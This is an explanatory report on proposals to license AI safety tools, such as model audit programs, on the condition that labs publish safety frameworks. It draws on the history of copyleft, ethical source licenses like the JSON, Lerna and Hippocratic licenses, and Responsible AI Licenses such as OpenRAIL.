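# Conditional Licensing of AI Safety Tools in Exchange for Public Commitments

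## The proposal and the licensing ideas behind it

Conditional licensing of AI safety tools is a proposed exchange in which an organization gives a tool to AI developers for free and they make a public safety commitment in return. Suppose a nonprofit writes a program that audits language models for dangerous behavior. Any AI lab may use the program for free if it publishes a frontier safety framework (a policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it will do at given thresholds) and reports its test results. A lab that declines has no permission to use the program. The same exchange could cover other safety tooling, meaning the software, models and data that developers use to test, filter, monitor or secure AI systems.

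The arrangement needs no new statute or regulator, because whoever owns the copyright in the tool can write the license terms. If enough labs want the tool, publishing a framework might become normal practice. The idea and most of its difficulties come from software licensing.

### Permissive licenses, copyleft and open source

Copyright law gives a program's owner the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A license is the owner's permission for others to do so, usually with terms. A license condition is a requirement that the user must meet for the permission to hold. In the example above, having a published framework would be a license condition. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a paper on how platforms police the AI models they host, software licenses emerged slowly from the 1960s and spread from the 1980s, when copyright came to cover software more firmly.

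A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets users do nearly anything with the code if they keep the notices, including building it into a product whose source stays secret. A copyleft license requires anyone who distributes the work, or something derived from it, to do so under the same terms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains why the project, a long-running effort to write free software, didn't put its code in the public domain. A company could then have altered the code and sold the result as a closed product, and the buyers would have lost the freedom that the first author meant them to have. The project kept its copyright and used it to forbid this.

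The main copyleft license is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), anyone who passes on a modified copy must license the entire work, including their additions, under the GPL to everyone who receives it. Each recipient automatically gets a license from the original licensors, so their permission doesn't depend on whoever gave them the copy. No one who passes on the work may add further restrictions, and recipients may remove any that are added. Someone who breaks the terms loses the license, but a first-time violator who fixes the violation within 30 days of a notice gets it back permanently.

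The GPL's conditions take effect when a program is distributed. A company may run or modify a GPL program without conditions as long as it gives no copies to others, and it need not accept the license to run the program. Because labs can audit their models in-house, a lab could adapt a GPL-licensed audit program and run it on every model it trained without taking on any obligations under the license. The license would not cover the models either, since a tested model does not contain the test. A safety condition like the one in the example therefore has to apply to use, which the GPL does not restrict.

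A tool maker also can't add the condition to just any code. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licenses that restrict what people do with AI, points out that the GPL bans further restrictions, so use restrictions can't be added to code first released under version 3. A nonprofit that built its audit program on such code would have to rewrite the GPL-licensed parts or give up the condition.

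The open source movement chose on principle not to restrict who uses software or for what purpose. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the criteria for an open source license. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, on the ground that the process benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute. Criterion 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, such as business or genetic research, with the stated aim of keeping commercial users in the community. The notes to criterion 10 also object to licenses that require explicit assent, because software reaches people through mirrors and disc collections where they cannot click "I agree". An audit tool reserved for labs that have made a commitment would fail criterion 5 because it excludes all other labs. The open source label also has practical value, because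 the standard for recognizing software as a digital public good accepts only licenses the Initiative has approved, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes.

Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, makes the best-known case against conditions on use in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He argues that a license clause against torture would achieve nothing, because the state enforces licenses and a state that tortures would exempt itself. He adds that people disagree about which uses are wrong. If every programmer could forbid some uses, a user would have to check hundreds of components before each task, and most users would give up and buy proprietary software. Stallman also thinks developers should not have this power, any more than a pen maker should control what people write.

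The worry about accumulation seems the most serious of these for safety tools. A lab can accept one condition from one nonprofit, but if twenty tool makers each wanted a differently worded framework, the lab's lawyers would have a good reason to avoid all of their tools. The comparison with a pen is weaker here, because an audit program has a narrow purpose and its maker wants labs to use it for exactly that purpose.

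### A viral license for AI safety

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak asked whether safety could spread through code as "free software" does under the GPL. They argued that most AI research projects build on existing code and libraries, and increasingly on pretrained models, nearly all of them under permissive licenses. If most of that material were instead licensed only to those who commit to safe practices, the first artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, would be more likely to come from people who follow those practices. The argument depends on the leading developers continuing to need other people's released work.

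The post offers a menu of clauses and no finished text:

- Anyone who builds on the code or models must publish the results under the same license or a stricter one.
- A company that reaches a certain degree of success must give away some of its earnings, to the world at large or to safety organizations.
- A licensee promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to general intelligence and to help it instead, a pledge Vendrov and Kozak took from OpenAI's charter.
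- Licensees accept some form of transparency or outside audit. The post concedes that this is hard without an auditing organization, and that full public transparency could help malicious actors.
- Before releasing a model, a licensee shows it to an outside safety researcher from a pool of reviewers, or else gives the community a week's warning with a detailed description.
- Licensees follow a fixed list of practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

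The proposed terms also include broad principles on user agency, privacy, avoiding bias, human rights and animal welfare. Vendrov and Kozak acknowledge that such promises are easy to make and guarantee little. They observe that environmental treaties seem to have worked best when they named specific milestones. But they also cite the Helsinki Accords, a Cold War agreement between East and West that never had treaty status and yet, by their account, eased border tensions and lent legitimacy to Soviet dissidents. They conclude that a license should contain both specific commitments and broad principles, and mark clearly which is which. This is sound advice for the audit tool, because one can check compliance with a term like "publish a framework that names the risks you test for", while "develop AI responsibly" mostly expresses a hope.

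Many safety measures do not exist yet, so a license fixed today will become outdated. When a program is released under a numbered version of the GPL "or any later version", the user may choose which version to follow, and a new version cannot take away permissions the old one gave. Vendrov and Kozak suggest a much stricter rule, which they call corrigibility, under which code licensed under any version would become enforceable under the latest. They admit that this might hurt adoption and enforcement so much that it would be impractical. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) suggests that letting licensors add restrictions later may have the advantage of encouraging them to stay attentive. A lab's lawyers would probably be more concerned that such a license commits the lab to terms it has not seen.

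Vendrov and Kozak suggest that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy decide whether a lab has broken the terms, perhaps with an automated benchmark so that it need not judge each case by hand. Courts would be the fallback. They find the ordinary legal remedies "quite compelling" because of past GPL lawsuits, though they note that a suit would not deter a state. The community could also apply pressure, as with international agreements that bind without courts. For a drastic violation, they consider suspending all publication of work that builds on the licensed code and models, which would also punish those who had complied. They leave open how a violator might be reinstated, but the GPL's 30-day cure period offers a model.

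Later writers have taken up parts of the scheme. In a *Science* article summarized in the forum post *How to troll for good*, Cason Schmit, Meg Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed combining copyleft terms with the tactics of "patent trolls", firms that make their money by suing over intellectual property. One reader doubted that this would affect the largest companies and feared it would put start-ups out of business. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) extends license duties from open-source training data to AI models trained on it. This approach could matter for a data set of harmful prompts, which a lab might well train on, but it does not help with a program used only for testing.

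### Would companies just rebuild the tool?

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on Vendrov and Kozak's post, who argued that the GPL's history counts against the plan. Large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write their own closed versions, the commenter said, and lawsuits only make them more careful. The commenter found it hard to imagine software so good and so difficult to replicate that Google would let a viral license into its private code, since big technology companies have more data and engineers than anyone for building a substitute. The commenter offered little evidence, linking a 2011 news article about Google and a 2017 piece on the GPL's decline, and admitted to having found no statistics on usage. The GNU Project, which also gives no numbers, claims the opposite about employers whose programmers have improved copyleft code at work. It says that when these employers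 are told the law allows distribution only as free software, they usually release the improvements.

Vendrov replied that the GPL is close to a worst case for a big company, since it stops the company from keeping software proprietary and can strengthen competitors. Most of the proposed safety clauses, he argued, would add little overhead, if any. Only the corrigibility clause looked comparably dangerous to him, because a company might feel it was giving a third party control over its future. The critic largely agreed, and added that even a license with no practical force would put a reminder about safety at the top of every code repository. *Stronger Together* (2023) makes the related point that programmers choose the GPL partly for the values it conveys to other programmers.

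The reply is right that the burden is small, at least for the milder clauses, but less convincing on whether it is small enough. Company lawyers already review the licenses of outside code, as *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* observes, and unfamiliar restrictions mean more review. Another commenter argued that labs would keep all their profits and would only be following protocols that serve their own interests, since no major company wants to cause human extinction. But signing changes nothing for a lab that would follow the protocols anyway. The condition only affects labs that would otherwise do less, and it places a real burden on them.

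Rebuilding has become cheaper since that exchange. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that copyleft always relied on rewriting software costing more than complying with its license, and that AI coding assistants are removing that difference, starting with small libraries. The leading case is chardet, a Python module that guesses which character set a text uses. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the module had always carried the LGPL, a less restrictive relative of the GPL, until its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0 under the MIT license. According to Hatta, Blanchard used an AI agent to rewrite the module in roughly five working days, and a comparison found under 1.3 percent structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim independence.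 Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no current basis for holding the new code to the old license, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) republished. No court had ruled when Hatta wrote.

Blanchard had maintained chardet for over a decade, so a stranger might need longer. Still, the case suggests a rough limit on what a tool maker can ask, because a lab will not accept a commitment more burdensome than rewriting the tool. That limit is now very low for a short audit script. It is higher for tools whose value lies in things an AI assistant cannot regenerate from a description, such as expert-written test data.

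### Limits on use and promises about conduct

Some of the clauses Vendrov and Kozak list cover only the licensed work and its results, such as red-teaming a model built on the licensed code. Others cover the whole company, such as giving away windfall earnings or dropping out of a race. The first kind is a behavioral-use clause, which forbids or requires particular uses of the licensed work. The second is a conduct commitment, a promise about how the licensee runs its organization, beyond how it uses the tool.

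If the audit program came with a rule against using it to find weaknesses in other people's systems, a lab could comply by being careful with the program. If the condition is instead the published framework, the lab could use the program properly and still be in breach, because it withdrew the framework or released an unrelated model without reporting any tests.

Existing licenses nearly always contain the first kind of term. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* mentions licenses that sought to prevent military use, and the JSON license, which states that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), the main family written for AI, work the same way. For example, one might forbid relying exclusively on a model to diagnose a patient. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) compared licenses of this type and found that all of them require the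 original use restrictions to stay in place downstream. These restrictions cover use of the model but not the rest of a user's business. Even for this narrower purpose, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* judges RAIL terms insufficient on their own to govern downstream harm.

A conduct commitment is in one respect easier to police than a use restriction, because anyone can see whether a framework is on a lab's website, while misuse of a tool happens on a company's own machines. It is much harder to see whether the lab follows the framework. The license would also have to specify whether a lab that stops using the audit program may take its framework down. Use restrictions hardly raise this question of duration, since a lab that has stopped using the program is no longer misusing it.

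The exchange can change how the industry behaves only if five things all hold. Even if each had a generous 80 percent chance, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three.

1. The condition is clear. One commenter on the viral license put the test well: a lawyer should be able to decide "whether his employer was obeying it".
2. Labs accept it, when they could refuse, use another tool or write their own.
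3. The law upholds it, although the promise concerns matters far from the copying of a program.
4. Someone finds breaches and punishes them, which takes money and staff that a small nonprofit may not have.
5. The promise changes conduct, so that a lab which publishes a framework to get the tool then tests more, or releases more cautiously, than it would have done without it.

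## Ethical source licenses and conditions on who the user is

An ethical source license denies permission to users who breach stated ethical or human-rights standards. Most of these licenses contain only behavioral-use clauses. A few also include conduct commitments about whom a company sells to, how it treats its staff or what it publishes about its suppliers. Those few are the closest precedent for a safety tool license that requires users to publish a framework.

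### "Good, not Evil"

The JSON license shows that a single added sentence can cause trouble. Douglas Crockford, a prominent JavaScript developer, created it in 2002 by adding a rule about Good and Evil to the MIT license. He applied it to tools that many programmers came to rely on, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and a Java library for handling JSON data. Richard Fontana (2017), in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, could not tell whether Crockford meant the rule as a joke, an oblique political statement or both.

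Most users kept using the software. They could convince themselves that they were not engaged in evil, as the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker writes in *Good and not Evil* (2019). Organizations that distribute other people's software were much stricter. The Free Software Foundation classed the license as non-free, reasoning that the restriction might be unenforceable but that nobody could presume so. A contributor to Debian, a volunteer-built version of Linux, asked Crockford to change the license. His final answer is quoted in Debian's *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010): "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software." Two years later, a developer filed bugs against every package that contained the clause, according to Debian's *RFC on MBF* (2012). Fedora, another version of Linux, does not allow the license either, as Izdebski (2019) told a packager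 who asked.

IBM's lawyers wanted an exemption, so Crockford gave permission for IBM, "its customers, partners, and minions to use JSLint for evil". This satisfied them, by his account in Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*.

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open source projects, took the longest to reject the clause. It had accepted the clause because it was "clearly a joke", Black Duck reports, but came to fear that lawyers at companies using its software would take it seriously. In October 2016 one member complained that the license was hindering adoption. In *JSON License and Apache Projects*, Jagielski (2016), the foundation's head of legal affairs, then banned new uses and gave existing projects until April 30, 2017 to find a replacement. He conceded that users had raised no real "outcry", and the only reason he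 gave was that the Open Source Initiative had not approved the license.

Crockford's Java library later went into the public domain. But Basjes complained to the library's maintainers that major projects such as Spring still kept their old workarounds, because "public domain" is not a recognized open source license.

These distributors could reject the license without deciding what counts as evil, because it was enough that a cautious lawyer downstream might worry about it. A safety condition can be far more precise than Crockford's sentence, but Jagielski's reason for the ban would also apply to it.

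### Lerna's list of banned companies

Lerna is a free tool for managing large JavaScript projects made of many packages. On August 28, 2018, its developers changed its MIT license to bar 16 organizations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), among them Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir, Dell and Johns Hopkins University. Jamie Kyle, the developer behind the change, said in Vice's *Major Open Source Project Revokes Access to Companies That Work with ICE* (2018) that he had known for years that Palantir used Lerna, but could no longer tolerate it after watching a video of a toddler reunited with his family following months in detention. The developers could confirm only Microsoft and Palantir as users. Palantir replied that its contracts were with a different part of ICE, which investigates trafficking and other serious crime.

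Under the terms of the announcement, the companies could not buy a license and could regain their rights only by "publicly tearing up your contracts with ICE" (quoted in FOSS World News, 2018). This is close to the exchange proposed for AI safety tools, but the license itself did not include the offer. Meeker (2018), in *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens*, copied the clause before it was removed. It states only that the license "shall not be granted" to the named entities and their subsidiaries because of their "collaboration" with ICE. A company that ended its contract would have stayed on the list until somebody edited the file.

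Meeker also pointed out that "shall not be granted" could mean that the companies never had a license or that they would not get one in future, and that the clause did not define "collaboration." It was therefore unclear whether a company that obeyed a subpoena had collaborated, or whether a listed company that had done nothing was still barred. Most of the expert opinion that TechnoLlama's *Fake GNUs* surveyed held that the change affected only the new version, and anyone could have continued the project from the old one.

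The restriction lasted two days at most. Vice put it at under 24 hours, though its own reports date the change to Tuesday and Kyle's removal from the project to Thursday morning. Daniel Stockman, the only active core contributor at the time, had agreed to the change but later apologized for it. In the apology, reprinted in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, he called the clause "unenforceable" and its impact "almost 100% negative". Stockman told Vice that he considered ICE monstrous but that a license change would neither abolish it nor hurt its contractors. He said Kyle was removed for past breaches of the project's code of conduct. Kyle suspected that Microsoft employees were involved, which Stockman denied. Kyle later wrote a personal license with a longer list, adding Walmart, Apple, Tesla and four others over their treatment of workers or unions.

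The Lerna case provides little evidence about whether companies would give up a contract to keep a tool, because none of them had time to choose. It does show that a project with several contributors can split over such a condition before any user responds. A nonprofit that owns all the code in its audit program would not have this problem, but one that accepts outside contributions might.

A year later, a company did change its conduct toward ICE under pressure from programmers, without any license clause. Meeker recounts that in September 2019 a former employee of Chef, a software firm, took down a small code library of his that Chef's customers depended on, in protest at the firm's ICE contract. Chef quickly restored the code from a copy, but the controversy continued until the firm promised not to renew its ICE contracts. Meeker credits the public advocacy for this and calls the takedown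 "toothless". Their effects are hard to separate because they happened together, but the takedown at least gave the advocates an occasion to speak out.

The Anti-996 License, from the same period, is properly drafted as a condition on conduct. Its name refers to a work schedule of nine to nine, six days a week. Licensees must comply with the labor laws of their jurisdiction or, if it has no adequate labor laws, with core international labor standards. They must also not stop workers from reporting violations, according to *Rise of Ethical Source Software Licenses*, an advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (Kofman, 2020). None of these conditions concerns what the software is used for. Meeker, who thinks poorly of these licenses in general, calls it the most professional and serious of them and says it generated robust discussion of working conditions, but she considers it as much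 advocacy as licensing.

### The Hippocratic License, from use to conduct

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, released the Hippocratic License in September 2019 and later co-founded the Organization for Ethical Source, the nonprofit that now maintains the license. The license has changed so much that criticism of one version often doesn't apply to the next.

| Version | Ethical standard | Main additions |
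|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No use that knowingly harms the well-being of "underprivileged individuals or groups" | |
| 1.1 | No use that knowingly harms anyone in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | |
| 1.2 | As in 1.1 | Licensees who run a service must bind its users too; if a court strikes one term, the rest stands |
| 2.0 | No use that violates laws protecting human, labor, privacy and similar rights | First version drafted with lawyers' help; 90 days to answer an allegation |
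| 2.1 | As in 2.0, and all use must be consistent with human rights principles | Arbitration; the licensee's rights end if a court strikes the ethical terms |
| 3.0 | A list of things the licensee must and must not do | Optional modules; a right for victims to sue; 30 days to fix a violation |

Every version of the Hippocratic License up to 2.1 governs use of the software. Version 3.0, from October 2021, governs the licensee's conduct more broadly, although the Organization for Ethical Source announced it as a license that prohibits the use of software in violation of human rights. The full text, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0*, places duties on "the Licensee" that do not mention what the software is doing at the time. For example, a company that used a licensed mapping library only to draw its office floor plan would breach the license by underpaying women in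 its warehouse. In the terms of the safety-tool proposal, the drafters moved from behavioral-use clauses to conduct commitments.

Suppose an AI lab installs a library under the basic version of 3.0, without any modules. To keep its rights, the lab must:

- give equal pay for equal work, apart from differences based on seniority, merit, output or another factor that isn't discriminatory;
- allow reasonable limits on working hours and paid holidays, and leave workers free to organize;
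- not discriminate by race, sex, age, religion and similar traits;
- not interfere arbitrarily with anyone's privacy without that person's express written consent;
- not harm the environment in ways that break local, national or international law;
- pass the license on with every copy, and release anything derived from the code under it;
- accept a legal duty of care toward people harmed anywhere in its supply chain.

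Ordinary law already holds the lab to much of this, at least in rich countries, but the consequences of a violation are different under the license. If someone notifies the lab of a violation, the lab has 30 days to fix it or lose its rights. If a court or similar body finds that the lab broke one of the ethical standards, its rights end immediately. On a plain reading, a large employer that lost one discrimination suit would lose the right to use the library the same day.

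Developers can then add any of 16 modules. Some restrict who a licensee's customers can be, such as the one that excludes anybody who sells goods or services to a law enforcement agency. Others exclude anybody who appears on an outside list, either the Carbon Underground 200 (a register of fossil fuel companies) or the boycott targets on the website of the Boycott, Divestment, Sanctions movement. Another requires companies with a board to give 30 percent of the seats to workers who earn no more than twice what the lowest-paid worker does.

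The most relevant module here is Supply Chain Transparency, which requires the licensee to publish clear data about its manufacturers, subcontractors and other suppliers on its website, where the public can find it through a search engine. A license condition requiring a safety framework would likewise make the licensee publish a document about its own organization. The module specifies where the data must appear and which kinds of supplier it must cover, and an audit tool's license would need to describe the framework in at least as much detail. The module does not specify how often the licensee must update the data.

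#### Victims' right to sue

Section 4, the most unusual part of the Hippocratic License 3.0, makes each licensee accept a duty to everyone its supply chain directly affects. If the licensee or one of its suppliers breaks an ethical standard, a victim may sue the licensee, even if the licensee was not directly responsible. The section relies on negligence law, under which a person who sues must show that the defendant owed them a duty, broke it, and thereby caused them harm. Sameeul Haque, the staff attorney who led the drafting, explains in Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* that a defendant can owe such a duty by voluntarily taking it on.

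This would spare a small library's developer from having to bring every case. But a company could also take on liability for a distant factory just by installing a small piece of code, and corporate lawyers seem unlikely to knowingly agree to that. An equivalent for AI safety might let people harmed by a model sue a lab that had broken its own framework. Whether courts would accept such an arrangement depends on general rules about third parties.

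#### What happens if a court strikes the ethics

Contracts usually contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the contract in force if a court strikes one part. Under version 1.2, a company that persuaded a court to throw out the "no harm" term would therefore have kept its right to use the software without having to follow that term. Under version 2.1, if a court finds the human rights terms unenforceable against a licensee and does not repair them, that licensee's rights in the software are void, so a violator gains nothing by attacking the license. Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use*, a lawyer's assessment of version 2.0, notes that conventional open source licenses get the same protection from copyright law, since nobody may use the work without a valid license.

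Version 3.0 keeps the rule but drops the words "against Licensee", so a reader might wonder whether a ruling in someone else's case could end every licensee's rights. The Organization for Ethical Source's FAQ says that a court would strike the bad term and "the remainder of the license remains intact", but the license text provides the opposite for the ethical standards. Companies will go by the text, so a tool maker who borrows the clause should make sure that any accompanying explanation matches it.

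### Objections and the drafters' replies

In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Bruce Perens argues that courts would not enforce version 1.0 of the license in any way that changed a violator's behavior. Perens wrote the rules that became the Open Source Definition, partly in reaction to an older University of California license that barred the South African police from using a circuit simulator. The police had never needed a circuit simulator, and the ban stayed in the license after apartheid ended.

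He makes four arguments against Ehmke's license. Copyright governs copying, so it offers no natural way to judge whether somebody has hurt the poor. Many of the worst offenders are governments, which copyright law may not reach. Users have given too little consent. The terms also contradict themselves, because any business that competes successfully does economic harm to its rivals, who might then count as underprivileged. This last argument was a good one against version 1.0, and Ehmke soon dropped the word "underprivileged". The other three do not depend on the wording and apply more strongly to version 3.0, which has even less to do with copying.

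The most common complaint is vagueness. Kofman, writing about version 2.0, calls its ban on violating laws that protect human, privacy, economic "or similar rights" broad and subjective. A multinational could hardly be certain of complying in every country. If it built the code into a product and a customer used that product to invade people's privacy, the company might be in breach because of the customer's actions. Kofman adds that the license can delay a potential investment in a company or its sale, which programmers rarely think about. The investors' or buyer's lawyers go through the company's code and may ask it to replace any component with unusual terms.

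*Ethical open source licensing* (Weimer, 2020) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Ehmke answered that human rights are "not a fuzzy grey area", since the world's nations agreed on them. Florian Weimer accepted that the rights themselves are reasonably clear, but replied that people disagree about who can violate them and how to weigh one against another. Haque argues more generally that the law codifies ethics all the time, in rules for lawyers and doctors and even in homeowners' agreements about loud music. That seems right, but those rules come with a body that interprets them, and most licenses don't.

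Kyle Mitchell, in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, made this point from a more sympathetic position. Mitchell showed that the Universal Declaration, a statement of high principle, works badly as a rulebook. One article gives men and women the right to marry. Does the license then allow a government office that turns away same-sex couples to use the software to process marriage applications? Mitchell advised, "Don't incorporate your code of ethics by reference," and recommended that drafters write the rules themselves and set out a process for deciding whether somebody has broken them.

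The drafters adopted some of this. Version 2.1 sends disputes over human rights principles to arbitration and makes the documents public, and a licensee who refuses to take part loses the license. Version 3.0 spells out its prohibitions and cites the treaties only for context. But 3.0 drops the arbitration clause, and its modules again incorporate outside documents by reference, in a riskier form, because the owners of a boycott list can add a company at any time. A safety license that required compliance with "current industry commitments", or with a framework template on a nonprofit's website, would have the same weakness.

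Even a clear and enforceable license might achieve little. Meeker points out that the only real remedy for breaking a license condition is an order to stop using the software, and Weimer expected that violators would "just stop using the software". That would be harmless with a mapping library, but a lab that drops a safety tool such as an audit program to escape its conditions may test its models less.

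The drafters have an answer to this, but it changes the goal. In a draft set of answers, the Organization for Ethical Source's *The Hippocratic License* concedes that no license will stop an abusive state. The purpose is "to cause friction" for the companies that help such a state, by making their support more expensive, much as layers of computer security slow an attacker without guaranteeing safety. *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022), a post by a programmer who put the license on personal projects, compares it to laws against discrimination in hiring, which it says people also called unenforceable but which made potential violators think twice. The programmer also imagines a major project adopting the license, so that companies would have to affirm publicly that they respect human rights, but calls this a pleasant daydream.

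Friction is a reasonable aim for software that somebody wants to keep out of the wrong hands, but it suits an audit program poorly because the nonprofit wants every lab to run it, especially the careless ones. Friction also deters the wrong users. Sonar's lawyer expected a company with a high tolerance for risk to exploit any ambiguity, while a conscientious nonprofit would respect the spirit of the license and might have to turn the software down. The daydream about public affirmation suits an audit program better, but it needs a tool so widely used that companies would rather sign than do without it.

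### How many projects use these licenses

There is no reliable count of projects under ethical source licenses. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'*, a guide for researchers, calls adoption "relatively limited". The best partial figure comes from *Hippocratic License 2.1*, an undated page on the package index Libraries.io, which lists 61 projects in TypeScript, 54 in Ruby, 23 in JavaScript and a handful in other languages. That leaves out projects never published as packages and those under other versions of the license. Package registries hold millions of projects, so the share is tiny.

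A few of the adopters are popular, however. React-leaflet, which puts interactive maps into web pages, had 615,390 downloads in one week according to its undated npm registry page, *react-leaflet*. Spectra Assure's security report, also titled *react-leaflet*, records 66 million downloads since 2021 and about 1,070 dependent packages. Vcr, a Ruby tool that replays recorded web traffic in software tests, had over 15,000 dependent repositories when it switched to the license in 2020. The animation library Animate.css adopted the license for its main repository, but the packaged copy that most people install still carried MIT terms. When a user asked about this in GitHub's *The license on NPM is still listed as MIT*, a maintainer told them to feel free to use that copy.

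Downloads are poor evidence that users consent to a license. Registries count automated installations along with human ones, and Sonar's lawyer thought the vast majority of vcr's users would never notice the new license. Organizations that did notice would mostly check it against a list of approved licenses, fail to find it, and stay on the last MIT version for as long as they could. Sonar's team did this on the lawyer's advice. A tool maker could prevent this by attaching the condition to the first release.

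Such screening seems to happen elsewhere too. Optimizely, which hosts commercial websites, does not let customers install packages under the Hippocratic License. A developer who wanted react-leaflet asked it to reconsider in Optimizely's *Whitelisting the Hippocratic License for Third Party NPM Packages* (2024). Urban Intelligence Platform's *Special License Notes* records that the city-planning platform's developers removed react-leaflet in December 2025 and switched to existing alternatives under permissive licenses.

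Version 3.0, which covers a company's wider conduct, shows the fewest signs of adoption. Its GitHub repository had 48 stars, a rough gauge of interest, in Ecosyste.ms data from October 2025, compared with 295 for the archived repository of the earlier versions. React-leaflet and vcr both use version 2.1, which restricts only the use of the software, so their popularity is not evidence that companies would accept a license that governs their wider conduct.

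## Responsible AI licenses and how their restrictions work

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), unlike version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, regulate only what people do with the licensed model, data set or program. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* requires such a license to forbid or restrict certain applications and to make anyone who passes the work on keep at least the same restrictions. The OpenRAIL versions otherwise let people use, change, sell and share the work freely. A letter at the end of the name shows what the license covers, so an OpenRAIL-M is for a model and an OpenRAIL-S for source code.

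### From a 2018 proposal to Llama and Gemma

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea of responsible AI licenses to 2018. Researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM launched the first two licenses, one for end users and one for source code, as VentureBeat reported at the time. The source code license (Responsible AI, 2019) is dated February 12, 2019. The group behind the licenses became the volunteer-run RAIL Initiative.

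In 2020 Danish Contractor of IBM Research, one of the founders, made the full case for these licenses with five co-authors in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They argued that nobody could enforce the ethical guidelines companies were publishing, and that laws were enforceable but took years to pass. A developer could use a license immediately and sue anyone who broke its terms.

The paper also showed how to write the clauses. Some of its examples turn a published statement of principles into license terms. Others are based on the known weaknesses of a particular model. For instance, the license for a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States would ban forecasting anywhere else, and the license for an image-captioning program that sometimes makes mistakes would ban using it to describe scenes to visually impaired people. Clauses based on a model's weaknesses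 are unusually easy to apply because each restates a tested limit of the product. The licenses that became popular mostly contain general lists of bad uses instead.

The first OpenRAIL-M license came with BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages. BigScience, a research project led by the company Hugging Face, released it on July 12, 2022, according to Contractor's *Responsible AI licenses*. People kept asking whether BLOOM was open, because other recent models had similar licenses that allowed only research. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that this confusion led to the "Open RAIL" label and to a general version of BLOOM's license that any developer could adopt. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, got its own version within days. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, followed in 2023 with a version by BigCode, a successor to BigScience.

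Each adaptation changed the list of forbidden uses, sometimes oddly. The Stable Diffusion version deleted two of BigScience's restrictions, according to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ. One required people to disclose that published content was machine-generated, and the other forbade impersonating people without their consent, for example with deepfakes. Both seem more necessary for an image generator than for a text model. BigCode's license, which covers a model that writes code, has versions of both.

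Meta and Google instead put the forbidden uses of their Llama and Gemma models in an acceptable use policy, a separate document on the company's website. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares how three developers deal with harassment. BigScience forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Under Llama's policy, they may not "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. Gemma's policy prohibits generating content that may harm people or encourage harm to them, including content that promotes hatred.

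These clauses differ more than they first appear to. On a plain reading, BigScience's wording covers a scathing restaurant review, because the review disparages the owner. Llama's wording probably doesn't, but its word "facilitate" might cover a company that merely lets its customers use a chatbot to bully each other. Llama 2's license also sets extra terms for anyone with more than 700 million monthly active users. That condition does depend on who the licensee is, but it concerns size, not safety.

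### Inside the Stable Diffusion license

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) is the license for Stable Diffusion. It grants free, worldwide, perpetual and "irrevocable" permission to copy, adapt and distribute the model, subject to the license's terms. A similar grant covers patents. The license does not cover the training data.

The grant also covers the accompanying code, which the license calls "Complementary Material" and defines to include scripts that benchmark or evaluate the model. The forbidden uses apply only to the model and its derivatives, and the duty to pass them on expressly excludes this code. The license therefore places no restrictions on how people use the evaluation scripts, which are the part of the release most like an audit program.

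An attachment lists 11 forbidden uses. Some describe a harm, such as exploiting minors or spreading false information to hurt people. Others rule out a whole activity, such as interpreting medical results or producing information for law enforcement and asylum decisions. One forbids any use that breaks a law. Two of the clauses on discrimination apply to a use that "has the effect of" discriminating, so a company whose hiring tool favored men would be in breach even if nobody had intended it.

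The flow-down terms, which carry these restrictions to later users, are broad. Derivatives include modified versions of the model and new models trained on its output to perform similarly. Offering the model through a website counts as distribution. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the agreement with the next user, provide a copy of the license, and mark any changed files. They may otherwise set their own terms and charge for the result.

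Paragraph 7 gives the licensor the right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. It is hard to see how a licensor could do either to a file running on somebody else's computer. The paragraph also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience wanted this requirement in case a model failed in a way that caused unexpected harm. Some users feared that it would force them to pay for every update, even when the new version was worse. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement.

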